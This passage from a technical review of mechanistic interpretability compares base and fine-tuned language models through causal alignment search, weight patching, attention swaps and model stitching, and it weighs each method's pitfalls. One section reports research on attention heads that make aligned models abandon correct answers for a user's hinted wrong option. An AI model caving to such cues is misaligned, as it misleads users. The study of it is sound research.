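*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows what each fit involves. The study asked Alpaca, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Ordinary DAS needs a separate run for each possible number of swapped coordinates, and Alpaca's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so the study used an extension called Boundless DAS. This method gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, with a movable boundary between high and low weights, and training moves and sharpens that boundary. The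 table shows the best IIA for four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | Approximate baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound, and is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

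The two algorithms that compare the price with a bound fit much better than the others. The rotation for the lower bound also worked on a price range that Wu and colleagues hadn't used to train it, with an IIA of 0.95. The rotation for both bounds had an IIA of 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the question, and also when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. In a Llama with random weights, the search found alignments with an IIA of up to 0.69, which is about the score for always giving the more common answer. The IIA of all these alignments fell to 0 on the same checks.

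To compare Alpaca with its base model, one would run the same four searches on Llama-7B. But IIA depends on how well a model does the task. The best score for the algorithm with both bounds was 0.71 on problems that Alpaca got wrong, compared with 0.88 on problems it got right. A base model usually makes more mistakes than its fine-tuned version, so it could score lower even if it used the same algorithm. Restricting the test to problems that both models get right would reduce this bias. Wu and colleagues suggest also modelling the errors, since an algorithm that makes the same mistakes as the network can reach an IIA of 100%.

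### Swapping a variable from one model into another

A more direct test moves the variable between models. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, learns a rotation matrix for each model. To move a variable from a donor model to a receiver, Grant rotates each model's activation with its own matrix. Grant then replaces the receiver's values with the donor's in the chosen coordinates and rotates the result back with the inverse of the receiver's matrix. The receiver runs as usual from there. This is the DAS formula, except that the source activation comes from another model and has its own rotation.

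Model Alignment Search trains its matrices on swaps in both directions and within each model. The within-model swaps discourage the shared coordinates from including information that a model doesn't use. Grant reports the accuracy of the worst direction. Stitching lacks these safeguards. It replaces the receiver's whole activation, so the learned map needs to produce only one adequate state for each behaviour. The map can also draw on information that the donor ignores. In small recurrent networks that count symbols, stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, while Model Alignment Search needed about four dimensions.

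The counting networks also show that the two protocols can give different results. Some networks were trained to repeat the count, some to give its remainder after division by 4, and others to round it to a multiple of 3. DAS found a single number variable in each network, but the variable didn't transfer well between networks trained on different tasks. This may be because a network trained to give only the remainder doesn't need to keep the full count. Fitting one number variable to each network separately would have made the networks look more alike than they are.

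Grant also fine-tuned several copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, some on toxic text and others on non-toxic text. Activations transferred better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. But two non-toxic models were not significantly more compatible with each other than with toxic ones, so the method didn't fully separate the two groups. Grant updated all the weights for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, about 17 times the rate that Loos and Eberle treated as high for full fine-tuning, so the copies may differ more from each other than typical fine-tuned models do.

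This experiment didn't test a particular algorithm either. The swapped coordinates could hold anything that helped the receiver reproduce the donor's text. To support a claim about algorithms, a swap has to target a named variable and produce an answer that neither model would otherwise give, as in the carry example.

### Carries before and after reinforcement learning

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries in checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. Its developers released one checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, another after preference training and a final one after reinforcement learning. The tests of internal carries compared the first and last checkpoints, so neither model was the base model. Both wrote out their reasoning before answering.

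Dalton first trained probes to read carries from the residual stream. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over layers, on problems of two to six digits.

| What the probe predicts, and where | Always guessing the commoner value | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry into a column, end of prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Carry out of a column, end of prompt | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
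| Carry into a column, two-thirds through the reasoning | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Carry out of a column, two-thirds through the reasoning | 54.8% | 58.0% | 57.1% |

The checkpoints are very similar, but the similarity is in a weak signal, since the probes decode carries only moderately well at the end of the prompt and hardly at all later. Moving the activations along a probe's learned direction didn't make either model favour the answer with the opposite carry.

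Next, Dalton ran Boundless DAS on pairs of four-digit problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that swapping the carry should change a single digit of the answer. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer once in the earlier checkpoint (1.6%) and eight times in the later one (12.5%). Directly pasting in the layer-27 activations of the eight tokens before the calculation never produced the predicted answer in either checkpoint.

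The search for the variable failed in both checkpoints, so the results don't show that they use different algorithms. A comparison needs at least one model in which the variable has been found. Reinforcement learning may have made the carry easier to control, which would explain the difference between one success and eight, but that difference could also reflect the quality of the two learned rotations. The swap left the other digits intact 62.5% of the time in the earlier checkpoint and 90.3% in the later one, so it did more general damage in the earlier checkpoint.

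The failure could have several causes other than a change of algorithm. Dalton tried DAS at four of the 32 layers, and the carry may be spread over more layers and tokens or encoded in a way that no rotation can isolate. Both models may also add by some method that has no separate carry. Or the model may work out the carry again from its own written reasoning after the patch. Dalton found that, in the final model, hiding the statement that uses a carry disrupted the next steps little more than hiding a random statement did. Hiding the preceding statement too, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted them more than hiding a random pair did. Dalton also knew of no earlier study that had changed a carry inside a language model and got the rest of the sum right, so there is no known success to check the method against.

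Dalton also moved activations between the two checkpoints, comparing each transfer with one from the same problem to control for the effect of crossing checkpoints. On 15 pairs of problems with naturally written reasoning, activations from a problem with the opposite carry raised the odds of the predicted digit by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. They worked about as well in the other checkpoint as in their own, as one would expect if both encoded carries in the same way. However, the effect on the complete answer was much smaller, and the analysis was exploratory because the same method had failed on the controlled pairs. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the checkpoints share a code, though it provides no good evidence that their codes differ.

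### Several algorithms for one network

A search can also succeed without identifying a single algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to output whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The study tested two algorithms that combine different intermediate logic gates, and both reached an IIA of 100%. It found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network. When the study instead found circuits first and interpreted them afterwards, it obtained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 valid interpretations each.

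If one team finds algorithm A in the base model and another finds algorithm B in the fine-tuned model, both algorithms may fit both models. Even if A fits both, the models may still differ in ways that A doesn't describe. To support a claim that the algorithm changed, researchers need to search both models equally thoroughly and find an algorithm that fits one but not the other.

It is unclear how far the problem extends to language models. Apart from added noise, the small network has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit its behavior, while a language task offers thousands of swaps to test an explanation with. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700, but training a network on up to four tasks at once lowered it. Language models are much wider, which might increase the number of mappings, but they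 also do many more tasks, which might reduce it.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also considers the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. That is reasonable for the inputs someone has tested. But in the invented example, "city" and "language" both fitted every landmark tested and differed only on Rio. Researchers who want to use an algorithm to predict a fine-tuned model's behaviour should therefore look for inputs on which the remaining candidate algorithms give different predictions.

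### Pathways that only the patch uses

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised a different objection, that swapping a subspace can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 when there is a carry and −1 when there isn't, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but later layers would add its value to the tens digit if it changed. The model gets the carry it actually uses from somewhere else. Swapping either coordinate on its own doesn't change the output.

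Now swap only the component along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. With a base of $(-1, 0)$ and a source of $(1, 0)$, the result is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the tens digit goes up by one, as expected from swapping the carry. DAS searches for directions that produce the expected output, so it could find this one and score highly. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report that it also occurs in subspaces with more dimensions.

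Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to the training and evaluation methods in those experiments. They also argue that a subspace which reliably predicts and controls the output is useful in any case.

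This reply works better for steering one model than for comparing two. Fine-tuning could switch on a pathway that is inactive in the base model, and DAS might then find the same "carry" in both checkpoints and hide the change. A partial check is to measure how much each part of the subspace varies on ordinary inputs. In the example, the second coordinate doesn't vary in the base model, but it would start to vary if fine-tuning switched on the pathway.

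### Maps that do the computing themselves

Rotations can separate variables only if the network stores them along straight directions. A more flexible map could also find variables stored along curves, but it may be powerful enough to create the variables it is meant to detect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on the map and under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. An unlimited map can then recover both inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's prediction after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network output that prediction.

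In one experiment, they compared checkpoints for which the right answer is known. They followed Pythia-410M, a small open language model, through its training on ordinary text. It started to learn the name task at around step 3,000. With an eight-layer non-linear map, the IIA for a simple name-choosing algorithm was nearly perfect at every step, even when the weights were still random. By this test, a model that couldn't do the task used the same algorithm as one that could. With a rotation, the IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

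One reply is that a perfect map may not generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The random Llama failed Wu and colleagues' robustness checks in the same way. Any claim that two checkpoints share a variable therefore requires, at a minimum, testing on new names or numbers. Running the search on a checkpoint that can't do the task is also useful, since a method that finds the variable there can't tell the other two checkpoints apart.

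Another reply is to allow only rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this on the practical grounds that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although some had been found in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that rotations are more trustworthy but say they can't justify it formally. Their rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even rotations can learn part of the task.

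More recent work makes this restriction harder to maintain. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites growing evidence that language models use representations too complex for simple linear descriptions, and finds that rotations miss meaningful variables in some tasks. Adding a more general linear map to the rotation gives the search more freedom, but also lets it connect unrelated features. In one experiment, the learned map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether its verb was singular or plural. If a more flexible map is used only on the checkpoint where the rotation fails, the difference between the two scores may reflect the maps as well as the models. Both checkpoints therefore need the same kind of map.

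## The view that the change must be located in the weights

Training changes a model's weights, and any difference between two checkpoints' activations is only an effect of that change, however carefully a researcher aligns the activations. When both models get the same tokens, their activations must first differ at a component whose weights differ. Later components that read from it may then behave differently even if their own weights are the same. On this view, explaining a new behaviour requires finding the weights that produce it. If those weights lie outside the old circuit, the circuit is intact but receives new inputs, and if they lie inside it, training has altered the circuit itself.

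### Sources and carriers

A hypothetical model has three components in a row. Component A multiplies the input by a weight, B doubles A's output, and C multiplies B's output by 1 and writes the result as the answer's score. The input is 1, and training raises A's weight from 1 to 3 but leaves B and C unchanged.

| | A's output | B's output | C's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 2 | 2 |
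| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Patching the fine-tuned activation of any one of A, B or C into the base model raises the score from 2 to 6, a transfer fraction of 1, so activation patching doesn't show where the change originates. Copying A's fine-tuned weight alone into the base model also raises the score to 6, while copying the weights of B or C has no effect because they are the same in both models. A is therefore the source of the change, and B and C are carriers.

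In this chain, one could also find A by looking for the earliest activation that transfers the behaviour. This is harder in a real model, because fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, so a component's activation reflects both changes in its own weights and changes in its inputs.

The weights that cause a change can be in different layers from the activations that transfer it. Laubrock joined layers of base and fine-tuned checkpoints and found that the weights that made the authorship judgements worse were in the early layers of both OLMo 2 and Apertus. But from mid-depth on, the states after the text were enough to transfer the change. Someone who had only patched activations at mid-depth could easily have attributed the change to the middle layers, which were passing it on.

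### Copying one component's weights

*Weight Patching* applies this idea by copying the weights of one head or one MLP neuron from the fine-tuned model into the base model. It keeps the prompt fixed and measures how much of the difference between the two models the copied weights reproduce.

For a head, it copies the query weights, which determine what the head attends to, and the output weights, which determine what the head writes to the residual stream. It leaves out the key and value weights because many current models share them among several heads, so copying them would change more than one head. For a neuron, it copies its columns of the gate and up matrices, which determine when and how strongly the neuron fires, and its row of the down matrix, which determines the vector the neuron adds.

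The behaviour in question is following instructions such as "write only in capital letters" or "use no commas". No single next token reveals whether a long answer will comply, so the method needs an internal target. The researchers ran the fine-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in its residual stream at one position. They did this for each layer, then chose the layer at which adding the resulting direction $v$ to the base model best restored the behaviour. In Llama-3.2-3B, the default choice was layer 17 of 28. The target measure $F(M, x)$ is the similarity between model $M$'s residual stream at that place and $v$. The restoration score for component $c$ is

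$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}\right]$$

This is a transfer fraction averaged over prompts, measured by similarity to $v$ instead of behaviour. A second score, $E_a(c)$, has the same form but replaces the component's activation with its value from the fine-tuned model and leaves the weights unchanged. A component with a high $E_a$ and a low $E_w$ appears to be a carrier.

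Copying neurons one at a time is slow. It took 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for Llama-2-13B, so the method also has a first-order estimate:

$$\text{Attr}(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p \,\dfrac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{\partial \theta_p}}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}\right]$$

The estimate multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of the target measure with respect to that weight, much as edge attribution patching does with activations. If a weight rose by 0.02 and the gradient is 5, it contributes about 0.1 to the numerator. The estimate takes 6 seconds for the 3B model and 28 for the 13B model. Its top 1,000 neurons include 80% of the true top 1,000 in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model. Exact copies of the leading candidates can remove false positives, but they can't recover neurons that the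 estimate missed.

### Early sources, middle routing, late execution

On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly picks heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly picks neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the middle heads from the fine-tuned model badly hurts its performance, but copying the same heads into the base model restores little. The early neurons pass both the removal and copying tests. *Weight Patching* therefore proposes three stages: early neurons produce a signal that an instruction applies, middle heads collect and route it, and late neurons turn it into text. Components after layer 17 can't affect the residual stream at that layer, so for the late stage the researchers measured how close the base model's next-token probabilities came to the fine-tuned model's.

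The best evidence for the early stage is behavioural. Copying the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model restored a substantial part of its instruction following, and choosing them by weight patching worked better than choosing them by activation patching. The distinction between sources and carriers predicts this, since a carrier's own weights may hardly have changed. The behavioural evidence also doesn't depend on $v$ being the right measure of success, because the researchers checked whether the answers complied with the instructions.

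A second check is less convincing. It traced the components that feed into the 20 strongest middle heads and found many of the neurons that weight patching had picked. For the capital-letters task in the 3B model, the average overlap was 0.51. But the tracing score multiplies the same weight changes by gradients derived from the same target measure, so some agreement was guaranteed.

The comparison of heads and neurons also favours neurons, because a neuron's copy includes all its weights, whereas a head's copy omits its keys and values. In Llama-3.2-3B, 5% of the neurons also have about four times as many copied weights as 5% of the heads.

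The internal target also limits the result, because only components before the chosen layer can affect the score. The absence of late sources therefore follows from the setup, though the concentration of neurons in the earliest layers doesn't. The direction $v$ also comes from the fine-tuned model. If the base model represents the same instruction along another direction, a copy that strengthens this older representation may not raise the score. A copy could also bring the residual stream closer to $v$ without making the model follow the instruction. The researchers could study only six kinds of instruction, because the directions for the other tasks in their benchmark were too weak to use. The three stages may therefore describe the instructions that a single direction controls well, rather than instruction following in general.

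### Putting base weights into an aligned model

Gupta and colleagues tried copying the weights of the heads that make models follow misleading hints. They say a model caves when it abandons a correct multiple-choice answer for the hinted one. The hint can be an opinion such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example with a wrong label. In three of five aligned models, resetting eight heads to the values they take without the hint undid 69–92% of the caving across all four types.

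A reader is a head that attends mostly to the letter of the cued option. A writer attends mostly elsewhere, but resetting it undoes many switches. Caving is the share of all cued prompts on which the model picks the cued option. If alignment had built cue-following into the query and output weights of these heads, replacing those weights in an aligned model with the base model's should reduce caving. The test used the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint of Tulu 3, a series of open checkpoints trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base.

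| Model being run | Weights copied into it | Caving | Accuracy without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu after supervised fine-tuning | none | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Tulu after supervised fine-tuning | base query and output weights of readers, writers or both, or one whole attention layer | 0.81–0.82 | – |
| Llama base | none | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Llama base | fine-tuned MLPs of layers 0 and 1 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
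| Llama base | fine-tuned layers 0 to 11 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The base model's weights work about as well in these heads as the fine-tuned ones. Copying the keys and values that Tulu's heads share with their neighbours made no difference either. In Gemma-2-2b, caving stayed between 0.95 and 0.99, compared with 1.00 without a copy. This is good evidence that alignment did not put the behaviour into the heads that Gupta and colleagues identified.

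The last two rows, the positive control, show that copying weights can change caving in this setup. But these copies go in the opposite direction from the main test, from the fine-tuned model into the base, and involve far more weights. They also raise the base model's accuracy on questions without a cue from 0.03 to as much as 0.72, so part of the effect may come from the base model becoming able to answer questions in this format at all. Copying the base model's early layers into Tulu would be a closer control.

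### Swapping attention patterns between training stages

The heads may have existed before alignment, but later training still changed how strongly cues affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues compared preference-trained Tulu and OLMo 2 checkpoints with the checkpoints that reinforcement learning produced from them. They measured susceptibility, the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the wrong option. On cues worded with varying confidence, reinforcement learning raised susceptibility by about seven percentage points in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

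To find where this increase comes from, they ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in the six layers just below the first reader (layers 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo). An attention pattern is computed afresh for each prompt and determines how much each position reads from earlier ones. The swap covered all heads and positions in those layers and left the trained weights unchanged. In both directions, it moved susceptibility 72–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level in Tulu and 61–62% in OLMo. The models still answered correctly when questions had no cue.

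Before running the experiment, Gupta and colleagues set a rule that these six layers must move susceptibility more than twice as far as any control set that avoided them and the reader layers. The Tulu experiment failed this test because two random control sets moved 63–74% of the difference. Both happened to include layer 17, which holds the main writer. The researchers noticed this connection only afterwards, then ran a second round of controls that also excluded layer 17. None of the 20 random sets drawn for each model moved as much as 30% in either direction.

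The second result doesn't support the original rule, because the researchers had excluded layer 17 after seeing that it worked, and they tested on the same questions. It does show that swapping attention in six arbitrary layers isn't enough. The effect comes from a region that includes both the middle layers and the writer's layer. In Tulu, layer 17 alone moved 64–68% of the difference, and adding it to the six middle layers raised their share only from 72–73% to 88–89%. This overlap is what one would expect if the middle layers change what layer 17 attends to.

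New types of cue gave a similar result. The checkpoints differed measurably in three of four model–cue combinations, and the swap moved 48–78% of that difference. One of the first controls again exceeded a preset limit, moving 47% of the difference in Tulu.

### Why the two results are compatible

Changing the heads' weights has almost no effect, while changing their attention patterns has a large one. This may be partly because the experiments cover different stages of training. The weight copies compare the base model with a model after supervised fine-tuning, and the attention-pattern swaps compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. A head's attention pattern also depends on both its weights and the residual stream it reads, so the pattern can change while the weights stay the same.

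The attention swaps therefore identify components that carry the difference between the two checkpoints. Gupta and colleagues narrowed the search by swapping only the queries in six middle layers, which moved 54–57% of the difference in OLMo and 46–50% in Tulu. But a head computes its queries by applying its query weights to its input, and either could have changed. Copying the query weights of those layers from one checkpoint into the other would help separate these explanations, but they don't report that test.

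The results fit a circuit whose heads exist in the base model and respond more strongly after later training because their inputs have changed. Whether the two models share this circuit depends on how far it extends, which locating the changed weights doesn't settle. A supporter of the weight-based view would count the circuit as shared and look for the source of the change in earlier layers. Someone who cares about the whole route from prompt to answer might not count it as shared, since the changed layers are part of that route.

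### When copied weights read the wrong inputs

The main objection to weight copying is that a copied component still reads its inputs from the receiver. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to the query and output weights of the heads they copied. If training also raises C's multiplier from 1 to 2 in the earlier three-component chain, the base model's score is still 2, but the fine-tuned model's becomes 12.

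| Weights copied into the base model | Score | Transfer fraction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.4 |
| C | 4 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 12 | 1 |

The separate copies account for 0.6 of the gap. The remaining 0.4 comes from combining them and has no single location, because C's changed weight adds 2 points when it acts on the base model's signal and 6 when it acts on the fine-tuned model's. If the interactions were stronger, each copy could have no effect alone even though both were essential.

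A null result in the other direction is ambiguous too. If training changed both a head and something elsewhere, and either change is enough on its own (an OR arrangement), putting the base model's weights back into the head would have no effect. Copying the fine-tuned head into the base model could reveal this, but Gupta and colleagues consider their own results from such copying weak, because the base models answer so few questions correctly in chat format.

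Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured such interactions for whole blocks of layers. The experiment splits each model at about 60% of its depth and runs all four combinations of lower and upper layers from a base model and its fine-tuned version. (This is equivalent to replacing the entire residual stream at the split.) The score $Y$ is the logit of the token that the fine-tuned model prefers minus the logit of the base model's choice, at the first point where the two disagree. With $U$ for the state that the lower layers produce, $L$ for the upper layers, and $B$ and $D$ for the base and fine-tuned models,

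$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)$$

and the interaction is $C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$. In the three-component chain, splitting after B gives $\Delta_B = 2$, $\Delta_D = 6$ and $C = 4$.

| Models | Upper layers' effect on base state | Upper layers' effect on fine-tuned state | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five base and instruction-tuned pairs | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |
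| Llama-3.1-8B and OpenMath2, on maths prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |

In the instruction-tuned models, the upper layers keep less than a third of their effect when they run on the base model's state. Replacing the upper layers made the instruction-tuned model's token the top choice 51% of the time when the lower layers were also from that model, but only 22% when they were from the base model. Weight patching puts each component into the base model, so, like $\Delta_B$, it would miss most of a contribution that depends on other changes. By contrast, the upper layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama fine-tuned on mathematics, work as well on the base model's state as on OpenMath2's own state, which suggests that the weights in one part of the network are enough for some skills.

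Some of the interaction could come from the mixing itself. $C$ equals the sum of the two original models' scores minus the sum of the two hybrids' scores. If mixing pulled both hybrids' scores towards zero, $C$ would be positive whenever the fine-tuned model favoured its token more strongly than the base model favoured its own. OpenMath2 is evidence against this as a general explanation, because its upper layers have a large effect but its interaction is close to zero. The scores also apply only to selected tokens, and at randomly chosen later disagreements the interaction was 56% as large.

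The released models differ in too many ways to isolate why their interactions differ, so Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats (plain text, JSON, XML and reversed). One model in each pair was given the format as an ordinary instruction and the other as a made-up code such as "::DAX::". Learning codes raised the interaction in all six pairs, by an average of 5.6 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. This is probably because the base model can already recognise "answer in JSON", whereas the lower layers must learn what a code means before the upper layers can act on it.

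The size of the effect is uncertain. When Zhou scored the target token without subtracting a competing token, the increase in Qwen fell to 2.2. In Llama, the interaction was negative in all three models that learned ordinary instructions and in two of the three that learned codes. In those models, the fine-tuned upper layers added more to the base model's state than to the fine-tuned model's state, as they would if the fine-tuned lower layers had already produced much of the change. Two models trained to give the same answers can divide the change between layers differently, and copying weights in only one direction would not reveal that difference.

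## Whether activations from one checkpoint can be read by the other

A transplant works only if the receiver's layers can use the donor's activations as they arrive. If a transplant fails, a supporter of the test concludes that the patched site carries nothing the base model can turn into the new behaviour. Someone who defines a circuit by its algorithm may reply that both models compute the same variables but encode them differently. A successful transplant is also open to doubt, because donor activations can change the receiver's behaviour without being part of a computation the two models share.

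### The same algorithm in rotated coordinates

Suppose a model classifies statements as true or false, and its residual stream has two coordinates. The first, $s$, is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second, $t$, is used only for some other task, and is +1 for formal wording and −1 for informal wording. A later layer reads $s$ and outputs "True" if it is positive.

In a second checkpoint, every weight that writes to the stream rotates its output by an angle $\theta$, and every weight that reads from the stream undoes the rotation. The state $h = (s, t)$ becomes

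$$h' = Rh = (s\cos\theta - t\sin\theta,\;\; s\sin\theta + t\cos\theta)$$

and the reading direction $w = (1, 0)$ becomes $Rw$. Since $(Rw)^\top (Rh) = w^\top R^\top R h = w^\top h = s$, the two checkpoints give the same answer to every statement.

Patching the second checkpoint's state into the first makes the first checkpoint's later layer read $s\cos\theta - t\sin\theta$. When $\theta$ is 90 degrees, this equals $-t$, so the model answers "True" to every informal statement and "False" to every formal one. If half of the true statements and half of the false ones are formal, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the two checkpoints use identical algorithms. Rotating the state back before patching restores every answer.

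At 10 degrees the later layer reads $0.98s - 0.17t$, which always has the same sign as $s$. The patched model makes no mistakes at any angle below 45 degrees. A successful patch therefore shows that the encodings are close enough for the receiving model to use, though they may still differ.

### Why fine-tuning makes a mismatch less likely

There is no reason to expect two models trained from different random weights to use the same coordinates for their activations. A fine-tuned model starts with the base model's coordinates, and rotating the whole residual stream would require matching changes to nearly every weight matrix. A pure rotation leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction, although large steps, or optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately, could still cause some drift.

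Experiments also suggest that fine-tuned models usually stay close to their base models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which the weights moved little and directions that control the base model's behaviour also controlled the fine-tuned model's. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) cites a related result about copies of a network that share their early training and then see the data in different orders. The loss can stay low all along a straight line between the two copies' weights, which would be surprising if the copies used different coordinates.

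A base model and its fine-tuned version sometimes have incompatible activations, so researchers need to measure compatibility for each pair. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) trained small models on false facts, then replaced the component of their activations along one direction with the base model's. In Gemma 3 1B, this did noticeable damage even for control directions unrelated to the training. They attribute the damage to a large divergence between the base and fine-tuned activations.

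Fine-tuning can change the scale of activations as well as their direction. Minder and colleagues found that activations in the Gemma 2 2B chat model have larger norms than those in the base model. Transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer uses it, so this difference matters less when a patch replaces the whole stream. But a patch of one head's output, or of a few directions, would be the wrong size relative to the rest of the stream.

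### Stitching with a trained map

If two models use different coordinates, researchers can train a map from one model's activations to the other's. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this form of stitching in 2015 for image classifiers. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021), many of Lenc and Vedaldi's stitched networks came close to the original networks' accuracy, and the early layers could sometimes come from a network trained on a different task.

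Bansal and colleagues turned stitching into a general way to compare networks. They point out that plugging one network straight into another fails even if the two differ only in the order of their neurons. So they train a simple map $T$, usually linear, and measure how much worse the hybrid is than the receiver:

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{T}\; \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell} \circ T \circ B_{\leq \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

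$B_{\leq\ell}$ is the donor up to layer $\ell$, $A_{>\ell}$ is the rest of the receiver, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the task. The penalty was at most 3 percentage points between networks trained from different random weights, and at most 5 points between networks trained with and without human labels. An untrained donor gave a high penalty, especially in later layers, so the map alone couldn't explain the low penalties between trained networks. Bansal and colleagues concluded that successful networks learn similar representations.

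Csiszárik and colleagues found how badly separately trained networks fit together without a map. They measured the cross-entropy between the hybrid's output and the receiver's, for which lower is better. It averaged 4.69 in one ten-class network and 6.99 in another, where giving every class equal probability would have scored 2.3. They then compared two ways of fitting the map. Task-loss matching trains it to make the hybrid's output right:

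$$\min_T\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{loss}\big(A_{>\ell}(T(B_{\leq\ell}(x))),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the right answer or the receiver's own output. Direct matching ignores the output and makes the mapped activations resemble the receiver's:

$$\min_T\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|T(B_{\leq\ell}(x)) - A_{\leq\ell}(x)\big\|$$

Task-loss matching recovered nearly all the accuracy in one of the networks. Direct matching worked well at many layers but failed badly at several others.

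### Maps that create the match

The higher score from task-loss matching may be misleading. In the invented landmark model, one fine-tuned version writes the local language where the base model writes the city, so a direct patch after layer 1 fails. A map trained on the task could send French to Paris, Italian to Rome and Japanese to Tokyo. The base model's second layer would then name the right country for every test landmark, and the hybrid's accuracy would look like proof that the two models share an intermediate variable. Direct matching would reveal the problem if some landmarks were in Lyon, since no map can turn "French" into Paris for one landmark and Lyon for another.

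Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found signs of this in real networks. They stitched every pair of 16 small image classifiers at every combination of layers. With task-loss maps, each donor layer worked well in every receiver layer at the same or an earlier relative depth, although they had expected it to match only nearby layers. The networks may preserve fine detail throughout, so that late layers still contain what early layers need, or the map may "hack" the receiver by giving it unusual activations that happen to produce the right class. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues measured how far the mapped activations lay from the receiver's normal ones. The mapped activations were usually further away than directly matched ones, but not by enough to settle the question.

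Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, ran a simpler check by stitching networks to themselves. In this test, each layer should be most similar to itself. Direct matching passed every time, but task-loss matching passed for only 64% of layers in one kind of image classifier and 24% in another, a small vision transformer.

They also trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detectors could almost perfectly distinguish activations produced by task-loss maps from normal ones. This sometimes happened even when the donor and receiver were the same layer and the map's training started from the identity, which was already a perfect match. Activations from directly matched maps looked normal whenever the resulting hybrid performed well.

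Balogh and Jelasity conclude that good performance after task-loss matching is weak evidence of similarity. Poor performance is still good evidence of a difference, they conclude, because training could adjust the map to exploit the receiver in any way that lowered the loss. Both studies used small image classifiers, so we don't know how large the problem is in language models. It is just as tempting to add a map there, though, and a linear map for a stream of 4,096 coordinates has nearly 17 million adjustable parameters.

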